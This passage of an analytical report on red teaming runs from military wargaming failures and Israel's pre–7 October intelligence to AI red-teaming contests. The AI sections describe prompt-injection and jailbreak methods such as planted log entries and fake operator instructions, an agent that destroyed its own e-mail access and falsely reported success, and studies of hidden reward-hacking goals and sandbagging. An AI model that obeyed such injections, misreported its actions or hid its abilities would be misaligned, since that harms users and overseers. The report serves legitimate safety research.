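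Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. A team needs some distance from the planners to stay independent, but it also has to know their plan in detail and talk to them often. The board's answer was "top cover", a senior official who protects the team and makes sure planners consider its findings in time to act on them, though the planners need not agree with them. Staff from Joint Forces Command told the board that they wanted red teams to start work before a concept had absorbed so much money that careers depended on it.

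One of the board's examples was a team the US Navy created in the early 1970s to find weaknesses in its missile submarines that the Soviet Union could exploit. The team had lasted three decades. It had steady funding and access to the details of the submarine programme, and it reported to a senior official outside the programme who could order changes.

The US missile defence programme took the opposite approach and gave its red teams no secret information about the system. In 1992 its advisers feared that experts were neglecting crude ways of getting past the defences, so the programme recruited small groups of young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees and asked them to beat the system. They used commercial software, standard machine tools and ordinary electronics, and several of their devices flew successfully in tests. More than a dozen groups had taken part by 2003,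 but the board could not tell whether they had much effect on missile defence. Their lack of secret information may have helped them think of simple methods, but it probably didn't help them persuade the engineers who had it.

### Sponsors who want a particular answer

Stephen Downes-Martin, a research professor at the US Naval War College, writes in *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014) that the people best placed to spoil a wargame are the game director's own superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play. The director lacked the skill and courage to object, so the redesign seriously damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had asked for the game.

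He advises directors to meet the sponsor in person before designing anything and to ask what the sponsor wants, why, why nobody has provided it already, and when the sponsor is leaving the job. The last question matters because officers usually move on after a year or two, and a report that arrives after the sponsor has left may have nobody to use it.

If a superior still insists on changing the game during play, the director should explain the likely damage, obey if given a direct order, and record in the report who asked for the change and what effect it had. Joint Forces Command's final report admitted the scripting in the 2002 game, but it wasn't released to the public until long after officials had claimed success.

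Anderson and Dilegge drew the advice in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) directly from Millennium Challenge. They are not neutral, since Anderson served on Van Riper's team and both men belonged to a Pentagon red team that supported the exercise.

| Rule | The failure in 2002 that it answers |
|---|---|
| Do not combine a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise | The live landings had to go ahead, so the white cell kept restoring Blue and weakening Red |
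| Do not let the people whose concept is on trial run the game | The command's concept staff oversaw Red, Blue and the white cell |
| Do not let them analyse the results | The command never released an independent analysis |
| Never claim that a single wargame has validated anything | The command's deputy commander claimed exactly that |
| Make a major game part of a programme lasting at least a year | The command held a rehearsal against Van Riper and ignored the results |
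| Beware of contractors who work for the concept's developers, and of people with pet projects | Contractors outnumbered the command's own staff for most of its history |

The fourth rule treats winning and losing differently. Anderson and Dilegge think a series of games can discredit a bad concept, but no game can validate a good one. This makes sense up to a point. If Blue loses, Red has found at least one way to beat the plan, while a Blue victory shows only that these Red players didn't find one in that game. But a defeat can also result from a fault in the game, so Blue's 2002 defeat needed checking too.

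Some evidence suggests that senior officers have become more willing to report a loss. General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said publicly that a later concept for fighting a major war had "failed miserably" against an aggressive red team, and the armed forces revised it. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) quotes Hyten's remark but adds that Blue players still dismiss Red's moves by saying that an enemy would never make them or that Red cheated. Sullivan, who has commanded Red in nine games, thinks a Red commander needs tact and good humour to get Blue to listen. He is probably right, but this also gives Red a reason to soften bad news.

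### Protection for people who disagree

Some of the guidance is meant to make disagreement less risky. NATO's 2023 wargaming handbook describes a wargame as a "safe-to-fail" environment, where a commander can lose without anyone dying. But losing can still damage the commander's reputation, and a captain who helps to embarrass a general may be punished for it later.

One exercise in the US Army's red-team handbook deals with this by hiding who proposed what. Everybody writes an idea on an unsigned card, the group shuffles the cards, and five people in turn score each one from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 25. In the harbour example from the start of this report, a junior officer could use a card to suggest that the enemy might hire away the tug crews, without contradicting anyone senior. The idea could still score poorly. If one reader sees the point and gives it 5 but the other four give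 it 1, it totals 9, while a dull idea that all five score at 4 totals 20. A team looking for surprises should therefore read the cards with the most uneven scores as well as those with the highest totals.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2013 guide to red teaming describes an independent team and tells commanders to plan for it from the outset, because red teaming doesn't work as an afterthought. The ministry's 2021 handbook gives more attention to techniques that ordinary staff can use on their own work. This makes red teaming cheaper and easier to start early, but staff who check their own plan have the same training and the same boss as when they wrote it.

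### Umpires as dominant players

Designers at the Naval War College and CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, tried to list all the ways a wargame can go wrong. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) started by recalling games that had failed, but worried that this method had no theory behind it. So they divided a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, participants and audience, and looked for possible failures in each.

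Weuve and colleagues' definition of failure is less satisfactory. They call a game "healthy" if it meets its objectives, provided a game can realistically achieve them, and they accept that winning support for a military doctrine can be one such objective. By this standard, a rigged game could be healthy if its sponsor wanted to sell a doctrine and the audience believed the result. They warn that a healthy game may have "noxious side effects", but a rule against deceiving the audience would have been clearer.

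Umpires cause a different problem, which is worst when the subject is new. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods break down on problems for which nobody has much data or experience, such as a regional nuclear war. The umpires then have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. They are the "dominant players", since everyone else has to respond to the world they describe, but designers treat them as impartial controllers.

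Suppose Red hires away the tug crews, and the umpire rules that this delays the ships by half a day, so Blue waits. If the umpire had ruled four days, Blue would have moved the brigade to another port. An analyst who studies only Blue's decisions may report that commanders prefer to wait, when Blue's choice depended on the umpire's guess about the delay.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies wargaming practice to the grading of AI systems. It reports that Downes-Martin's remedy is to study the umpires' behaviour as closely as the players', and to collect the players' reasons as well as their decisions. It also describes the "hand wave", in which umpires let events break the game's rules because they have lost track of their own assumptions. To address this, CNA tells umpires to write down the main assumptions behind each assessment. British guidance on games about influence goes further,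 asking umpires to give their reasons and say how confident they are. It also recommends rotating umpires and having a red team attack their rulings.

If the white cell had written down its rulings in 2002, Red's staff could have corrected its mistaken assumption about their phones at once. Recording a ruling lets other people find mistakes in it, and noting low confidence shows them which rulings to check first.

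### The US Army's red-team school

The US Army also set up a school for red teamers, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The U.S. Army (2014) dates the school to 2006 and says its mandate was to help students escape the influence of Western military thought. Coffee or Die Magazine traces it to 2004, when a Pentagon team found that groupthink was slowing commanders' response to insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The longest course UFMCS listed took 18 weeks and covered non-Western theory, world cultures and religions, and critical thinking methods.

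In late 2020 the Army decided to stop funding the school and spend its annual budget of $2.5 million on other priorities. Millennium Challenge had cost about 100 times that much. The school seems to have closed the following year. The decision was part of the Army's shift towards preparing for a possible war with Russia or China. At about the same time, the Army shut its Asymmetric Warfare Group, which studied insurgents' methods. Steven Bucci, a former special forces officer, called the school's closure shortsighted. There seems to be no published test of whether its graduates helped their units make better plans, so neither the school's defenders nor the people who cut its budget had much evidence for their position.

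### Three techniques

The premortem, the key assumptions check and devil's advocacy appear in many handbooks. A red team can use all three on the plan to ship a brigade out of the harbour in five days.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the *premortem*. The planners first make sure everyone understands the plan. The leader then tells them to imagine it has failed completely, for example that the brigade is still on the quay after ten days. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has listed them all, and then the group looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Writing alone keeps the first speaker from steering everyone else's answers. Because the leader has asked them to explain a failure, people can criticize the plan without seeming disloyal.

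A *key assumptions check* begins with the conclusion, in this case that the brigade can sail in five days. The group lists everything that must be true for the conclusion to hold, including things that seem too obvious to mention. For example, the ships must be able to leave the quay, so the tugs must be working and their crews must turn up. For each assumption, the group asks why it should be true, what could make it false and whether the plan would survive if it were. Then it decides which warning signs to watch for, such as a tug firm suddenly advertising for new crews. The method works only if someone breaks down "the ships can leave" in enough detail to identify the crews as an assumption.

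In *devil's advocacy*, a leader assigns someone to attack a judgement that nearly everyone accepts. The advocate goes back to the evidence and builds the best case for a different conclusion, for example that the port will close on the second day. The planners respond, and whoever is in charge decides whether to change the plan. The alternative case has to be specific, because an advocate who just objects to everything is easy to ignore. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes an army manual that recommends the technique when analysts seem unanimous on a critical issue.

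### What the experiments measured

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, spent decades studying how hearing disagreement affects people. In a 1987 experiment, she and Julianne Kwan showed students strings of letters and asked for the first three-letter word they noticed. Students usually read forwards and saw a word such as NOW. The experimenters then told them that other people in their group had read the letters backwards and seen WON. Students who heard that three others had done this tended to copy the backward reading, while those who heard that only one person had done it searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words overall.

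This is unusually direct evidence that a lone dissenter can help people find something that nobody has mentioned. The students looked in more places rather than adopting the dissenter's answer. The experimenters could count correct answers because a string of letters contains a fixed number of words, but a war plan has no comparable list of correct answers.

In 2001 Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a leader can get the same benefit by assigning someone to disagree. They compared groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups that heard a devil's advocate. One experiment used three versions of the advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, and the sincere dissenter led groups to more and better solutions than any of them. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of the view they already held. Nemeth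 suggested that role-players show no courage or conviction, so listeners feel less need to ask why a sensible person would hold that view.

Devil's advocacy can still be better than no dissent. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that decision makers did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged. Business-school experiments from the 1980s found that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. It therefore makes sense to look first for someone who already disagrees, and to appoint an advocate if nobody does.

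The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. In an influential 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He was citing a 1989 study in which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or uncertain. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when the event was certain, but whether it was past or future made little difference. The researchers counted and classified the reasons but didn't test whether they were correct. The study therefore supports telling a team that its plan has definitely failed, but not Klein's claim about accuracy.

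Klein later tested the premortem itself with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and compared the premortem with other ways of criticising the plan, such as listing pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if they were overconfident, but the experiment could not show how confident they should have been. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues warned more broadly in 2018 that a technique designed to correct one bias may push analysts into the opposite one.

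Researchers seem to have rarely tested the key assumptions check by itself. They have paid more attention to another structured technique, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks which evidence contradicts each one and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use this method or to work as they liked. Those trained in the method often skipped steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The method also can't help much if the true explanation is missing from the list.

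A RAND review of real intelligence reports was more encouraging. Hanauer and Connell note that reports using structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than others did. But the techniques weren't randomly assigned, so careful analysts may have been more likely to use them. A report that covers more outcomes may also still miss the one that happens.

Almost none of this research measures whether a team found an important option missing from its plan. A proper test would use real plans that failed for a known but surprising reason. Some groups would hold a premortem, others would spend the same time in ordinary discussion, and researchers would count how many groups of each kind named the true cause. If 20 per cent of ordinary groups and 35 per cent of premortem groups named it, researchers would need about 140 groups of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the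 difference. With five people in a group, that is 1,400 people, which may be one reason why nobody seems to have run such a test.

### Israel's devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence had a standing devil's advocate unit for about half a century before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Agranat Commission recommended the unit after investigating the surprise attack of October 1973. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for "the opposite is plausible", according to Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry*. By 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists.

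The head of the unit warned four times in the weeks before the attack, in which Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at a strategic assessment meeting on the 26th and repeated his case the next day at a debate before the head of military intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* bases this on his own account, in a letter he wrote that December, after the attack. He said both papers had gone to all the decision makers in the army and the government, but it is not known how many of them read the papers.

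He was right that Hamas would act, but apparently wrong about how. The headline of an Israeli television report, cited by Hanauer and Connell, quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". A commander who believed him might have added patrols and still been unprepared for thousands of fighters breaking through the fence in many places.

Other people in military intelligence had a detailed Hamas plan for a mass invasion, known as Jericho Wall, which was obtained in March 2022 and described the later attack largely accurately. An intelligence sergeant known as V. kept warning that Hamas was practising for it. A lieutenant colonel told her that the scenario sounded "imaginary". According to The Jerusalem Post, he either never passed her September warning to the head of military intelligence or did so vaguely on 3 October. Soldiers who watched the border reported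 people studying the fence with maps. A senior commander threatened one of these soldiers with a court martial if she kept talking about this "nonsense".

Senior officials did receive some general warnings. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) counts two documents from military intelligence and two from the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, which warned that the danger of war had grown, possibly on several fronts. Officials planned to send another on 8 October. The specific warnings stayed lower down, and nobody with authority put the two kinds together.

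An earlier alarm had also made V. easier to dismiss. Military intelligence warned of possible danger in April 2023, nothing happened, and officers decided they had wasted resources. During the war that followed, captured documents and prisoners revealed that Hamas had nearly invaded that April, and twice in 2022. Something similar may have happened before the 1973 war.

The Israeli military published its own findings in February 2025. According to a summary reported in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), it had assumed that Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one. That November an expert panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the military's inquiries. The journalist Lappin reports that the panel named six main causes, including a "lack of engagement" with the Jericho Wall plan. Military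 intelligence investigated itself and found no negligence by its staff. Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7* attacks that conclusion. In late November 2026 Israel still had no independent state inquiry, because the government and its opponents were fighting over who should appoint it.

DW quoted a military official as telling reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." That may be true of the generals, but their organisation had the enemy's plan in writing and a sergeant explaining it. So the surprise was lost at the last of the four points, where nobody acts. It wasn't lost one step earlier, although the lieutenant colonel behaved rather like an umpire who rules that a move has no effect, because his opinion bound nobody, and the border soldiers' reports and the devil's advocate's papers gave his superiors separate reasons to look again.

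Neither V., who believed what she was saying, nor the unit's head, whose job was to disagree, persuaded their superiors. Nemeth's experiments might lead us to expect V. to be more persuasive, but they measured how dissent affects other members of a group and are weak evidence of whether a superior will move troops. The unit's head was at a further disadvantage because anyone who must always argue the opposite will sometimes be right by accident, so a busy general can easily treat a real warning as routine.

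Hanauer and Connell suggest that a wargame of Jericho Wall could have tested the belief that Hamas could not carry it out. They also doubt that a larger devil's advocate unit would have changed the leaders' minds. The first senior officer known to have asked for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza was the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, in the early hours of 7 October. Even then, a partial response would have helped. The commander of one of the first battalions to respond later said that an hour's warning would have let him alert the villages' security squads and block the roads.

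The Jerusalem Post reports that the military now plans to expand the unit to the size of a brigade and have it second-guess nearly all the work of its analysts and of V.'s unit. The military's investigators didn't regard this as a major solution and put more weight on hiring people with broader academic training and keeping experienced staff longer, since a veteran might have connected Jericho Wall with earlier versions of the plan. A bigger unit will produce more warnings, but Israel already had many in 2023. The military might gain more from a rule that any officer who rejects a warning must reply in writing, say what evidence would change his mind, and send both the warning and the reply to his superior.

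## AI developers adopt red teaming, 2022 to 2026

Israel's devil's advocate unit was created to question its own side's beliefs. AI companies also have red teams, but they took the term from computer security, where a red team usually tries to break into systems. Most AI red teams attack a finished product, and whoever wrote their instructions decides which dangers they look for.

### From computer security to chatbots

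According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency began sending teams to attack classified computer systems as an enemy might in the 1980s. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, often called tiger teams. Many people with the right skills were hackers, whom governments had treated as criminals. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this treatment changed. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on computer security.

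From the mid-2000s, software companies released products faster, tested them less beforehand and relied on users to report faults. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each security flaw they report. Public contests to attack AI models are much more like bug bounties than like Van Riper's staff in 2002.

In 2022, Anthropic ran an early red-teaming exercise on language models, telling testers to "make the AI behave badly" (quoted in Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*). Other researchers that year had one language model attack another. The practice spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In August 2023, thousands of people tried to make chatbots misbehave at DEF CON, a hacker conference (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Red Teaming Large Language Models at DEF CON 31*). That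 October, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to red-team them and share the results. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the EU's AI Act requires such developers to disclose their adversarial testing.

Some security professionals thought the AI companies were misusing the term "red teaming". One told Singh and colleagues that people in his field look at tests for fairness or ethics and say "that's not really red-teaming". OpenAI had said in March 2023 that "stress-testing" might describe some of this work better.

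### The Gray Swan challenge

A typical exercise now begins with a list of forbidden outcomes. The organisers recruit testers, who try to cause them. A grader decides which attempts succeeded, and the main result is the success rate.

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran what was then the largest public exercise of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' own account, describes 44 scenarios. Each consisted of an agent with simulated tools, a harmful goal for the tester to achieve, and written criteria for success. The goals fell into four groups: leaking confidential information, adopting an aim that conflicts with safety rules, producing prohibited content, and taking prohibited actions. In one scenario, the tester had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it had been told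 its user was 14.

Nearly 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800. The organisers paid for the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. They hid the names of the 22 models and released the scenarios in four weekly waves. Testers could argue with the agent directly or use *indirect prompt injection* (hiding instructions in material the agent will read). For example, a false entry in a log file could lead an agent asked only to analyse the log to give every user access to every file on the system.

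An automated judge assessed each attempt first, and experts at the UK institute reviewed appeals. Appeals could correct only wrongly rejected attempts, because testers had no reason to contest a success the judge had wrongly granted. The organisers later used a stricter judge to filter the best attacks for a benchmark.

The testers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 (3.4 per cent) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 1.47 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode to 6.49 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (Gray Swan, 2025). Even at the lowest rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that every attempt was independent and equally likely to succeed.

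The rate also depends on how the organisers calculate it. Their paper gives average rates of 5.7 per cent for direct attacks, 27.1 per cent for hidden instructions and 12.7 per cent overall. The overall figure is almost twice the rate of the worst model on Gray Swan's list, so the paper and the list must use different denominators or averaging methods.

### New routes to a listed harm

The organisers did not have to foresee how an attack would work, and the testers found methods that a small staff might have missed. Some wrote text that looked like new instructions from the agent's operator. Others imitated the model's private reasoning, including a conclusion that the request was acceptable. Still others announced that the session had restarted under different rules.

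Several of these methods worked widely. Testers could insert almost any harmful request into one template, which succeeded in 58 per cent of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat the weaker ones as well, and some worked on models outside the contest. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Developers can use these results to improve defences, and they can compare models by testing each against the same fixed list of goals.

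A later contest set a harder task, in which testers also had to hide the attack from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the contest's 41 scenarios. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, helped analyse the data. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

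Software can now search for routes to harm too. *X-AgentRed* (2026) describes a system that maps 914 tools and 29,367 links between them. The system picks a harm from a list, finds a tool that could cause it and works backwards through the map to build a chain of steps leading to that tool. It then adjusts the user's messages until the harm occurs or the conversation reaches its limit. This method could find very strange chains of steps, but only ones that lead to harms somebody has already listed.

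### Harms missing from the list

In wargaming terms, Gray Swan's testers had free play over their methods but not their goals. Suppose a tester plants a false log entry to make an agent change file permissions, and the agent deletes the company's backups instead. If the criteria mention only permissions, the judge records a failed attack and the tester tries something else. The deletion remains in the conversation's log, but someone would have to look for it. One person reading 1.8 million conversations at a minute each would need about 15 working years.

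The prizes also gave testers little reason to report anything odd. RAND's crisis gamers avoided unfamiliar moves because they expected no visible effect before the game ended. Similarly, a tester who pursued an unlisted harm in 2025 would have earned nothing. The top five testers tied at 924 different successes, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. They had probably achieved everything the contest rewarded, so it could not show what else people that skilled might have found.

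Feffer and colleagues studied how much a red team's written instructions matter. They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, then took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's and Gray Swan's. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model then used each version to make 100 attacks on each of five target models. Of these 22,500 attacks, about 20,800 gave usable results.

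| Feature of the instructions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Included examples / did not | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Defined the harm / did not | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (about 1.31). A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model. The figures for examples and definitions are less certain because they come from only five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

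Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed". This is logically true, but their experiment did not test it, because they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how often testers find a harm that nobody named. Organisers usually can't measure what testers miss unless they plant a flaw beforehand, as some audits now do.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem with counting successes. Many exercises stop as soon as a model produces harmful text, without checking whether a person could use it or could have done as well with a web search. A list of successes may therefore include outcomes that matter little and omit more important ones.

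One remedy is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested this after a workshop on AI testing. For example, a customer-service agent might be allowed to read orders, reply to the customer and refund up to $50. If it e-mails the customer's employer, the grader can flag the message even though nobody predicted it. The method still misses harm done by permitted actions, such as a $40 refund to the wrong person. It also suits a general assistant badly, because the list would be enormous.

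### Two weeks without a list

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a much looser exercise in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents e-mail accounts, lasting memory, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Some agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents in any way they liked. The aim was to find failures that come from giving a model tools, memory and contacts, but the study had no fixed list of harms and no success rate.

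The researchers found at least ten serious security breaches, many of familiar kinds. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked, then handed over the whole e-mail that contained it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

A less predictable failure began when a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret from its owner. Ash revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete her e-mail. Ash had no tool for deleting messages, but when she pressed it, it offered to reset the whole e-mail account, and she approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own e-mail set-up, lost access to its owner's mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the provider's website.

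A grader checking only whether Ash had revealed the password would have passed the agent. People noticed the lost e-mail access and the false report because they were watching the whole system. Ash later posted about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where another agent put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. It's hard to imagine anyone predicting that outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that failures involving several agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to reproduce in the lab.

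Shapira and colleagues can't say from an exercise like this how often such failures happen or which model is safer. Their software was an early version with many faults, and Ash might have deleted the message if someone had installed the right tool. The researcher also pushed Ash towards the reset. But one example shows that a failure is possible, and the next organiser can add "destroys the owner's access" to a list of failures and measure how often it happens.

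An exercise that is open to the public can still have a fixed scope. In late 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, ran a pilot open to any adult living in the country. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. The organisers gave them three set tasks, one of which was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

That October, some of the best performers attacked office software in a two-day exercise at CAMLIS, a security conference. The organisers also asked them to judge whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for testing. The team found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report on the exercise never came out.

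### The argument over what red teaming is for

Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to question the plan for a system as well as attack the result. The red team would start before anyone builds the model, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, what new problems the system could create and what it must never be able to do. It would then continue through design, data, development and use until the system is retired. The question of what the system must never be able to do matters most here, because later testers can use the answers as a list of things to try to make it do.

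Singh and colleagues reached a similar view after 26 interviews and visits to three public events. They found that the public could only test systems that companies had already built. One practitioner told them, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." An ordinary user has no hostile plan for a tester to imitate, but can still come to harm. The two papers are not fully independent, since both have authors from the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance.

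In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) define red teaming more narrowly, as imitating a realistic attacker so that defenders can prepare. They treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of that work, and want AI testers to adopt habits from computer security, including agreed rules of engagement and a careful choice of which attacker to imitate. They mention the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field, but answer that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it.

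In their reply, Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer-security red teams. None of the AI papers reported the planning stage, in which a security team works out what the client has to lose. Sinha and colleagues want testers to do that planning and to examine whole systems as well as models, so they agree with their critics that attacking a model by itself is too narrow.

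They still differ over harms that no attacker wants. Testers who imitate a real criminal can find problems that aren't on the organisers' list, because criminals choose their own targets. Such testers would be less likely to find an agent that wrecks its owner's e-mail while trying to be discreet. Sinha and colleagues do consider treating a misbehaving AI system as an adversary inside the organisation, but in 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk. If security teams only imitate attackers, which is a reasonable choice, a developer needs someone else to ask what is missing from the list.

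### How OpenAI decides which dangers to test for

AI companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also list the dangers they test for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the leading developers often depart from established risk management practice. OpenAI's list has changed over time, and its frameworks include procedures for adding to it.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", including by following new research and watching for misuse.

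OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five tests that a danger must pass before the company tracks it closely:

- There is a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- OpenAI can measure the abilities that would lead to it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It could not happen in the same way with tools available before advanced AI, for example in 2021.
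- It would be immediate or impossible to undo.

The three dangers that met the criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion did not meet them, and OpenAI addressed it through usage policies and misuse monitoring instead. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to this change.

Unexpected dangers are hard to fit to the second test, because nobody has built a way to measure them yet. OpenAI partly solved this with a second list, which covers dangers that it researches but can't yet measure well, or that could weaken its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) mentions some of the additions, such as models that hide their abilities or resist being shut down. OpenAI reviews both lists periodically, and a group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend changes. The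 severity test would still exclude something like Ash's lost e-mail, even though a serious danger may first show up as a small accident.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws in California and the EU. It covers cyberattacks, the same four types of weapon as in 2023, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Its bar for severe harm is far lower than the older framework's, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. OpenAI had dropped the similar category of persuasion a year earlier, and probably added manipulation because of the new laws. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. The older framework remains the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026).

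The new framework also lists who may propose an update: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security and compliance officers, the general counsel and other top executives. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process, and the company must reassess the framework at least once a year and consider incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI may consult outside experts, but outside testers have no right to propose an update. An outside tester who finds a danger the framework doesn't list therefore needs one of those officials to propose the update, much as the Pentagon's red teams needed a senior official to protect them.

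## Audits with a planted secret, and AI as the tester

Organisers can measure what a red team misses by secretly planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the testers find it. AI researchers call this an *auditing game*. One team trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and the auditors try to work out what it is. Schelling compared a government's signals to a face hidden in a picture. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, so he has to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, the team that plants a fault can learn how hard it is to find by having auditors look for it.

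An audit with a planted secret is the nearest AI equivalent of a closed wargame, because the two sides work separately and only the organisers see both. But the team that plants the secret makes all its moves in advance and can't respond to what the auditors do.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the hidden goal of *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers) and then trained it to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors have copied, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to conceal a goal in its own replies may reveal it when writing as the user.

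### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game that included some models without a planted secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could catch *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A sandbagging model could stay below a safety threshold that it would otherwise cross.

The red team of three or four people prepared five models. It trained some of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, each of these sandbaggers had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, which proved that it still had the ability. The red team did not train the other models to sandbag, but it could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

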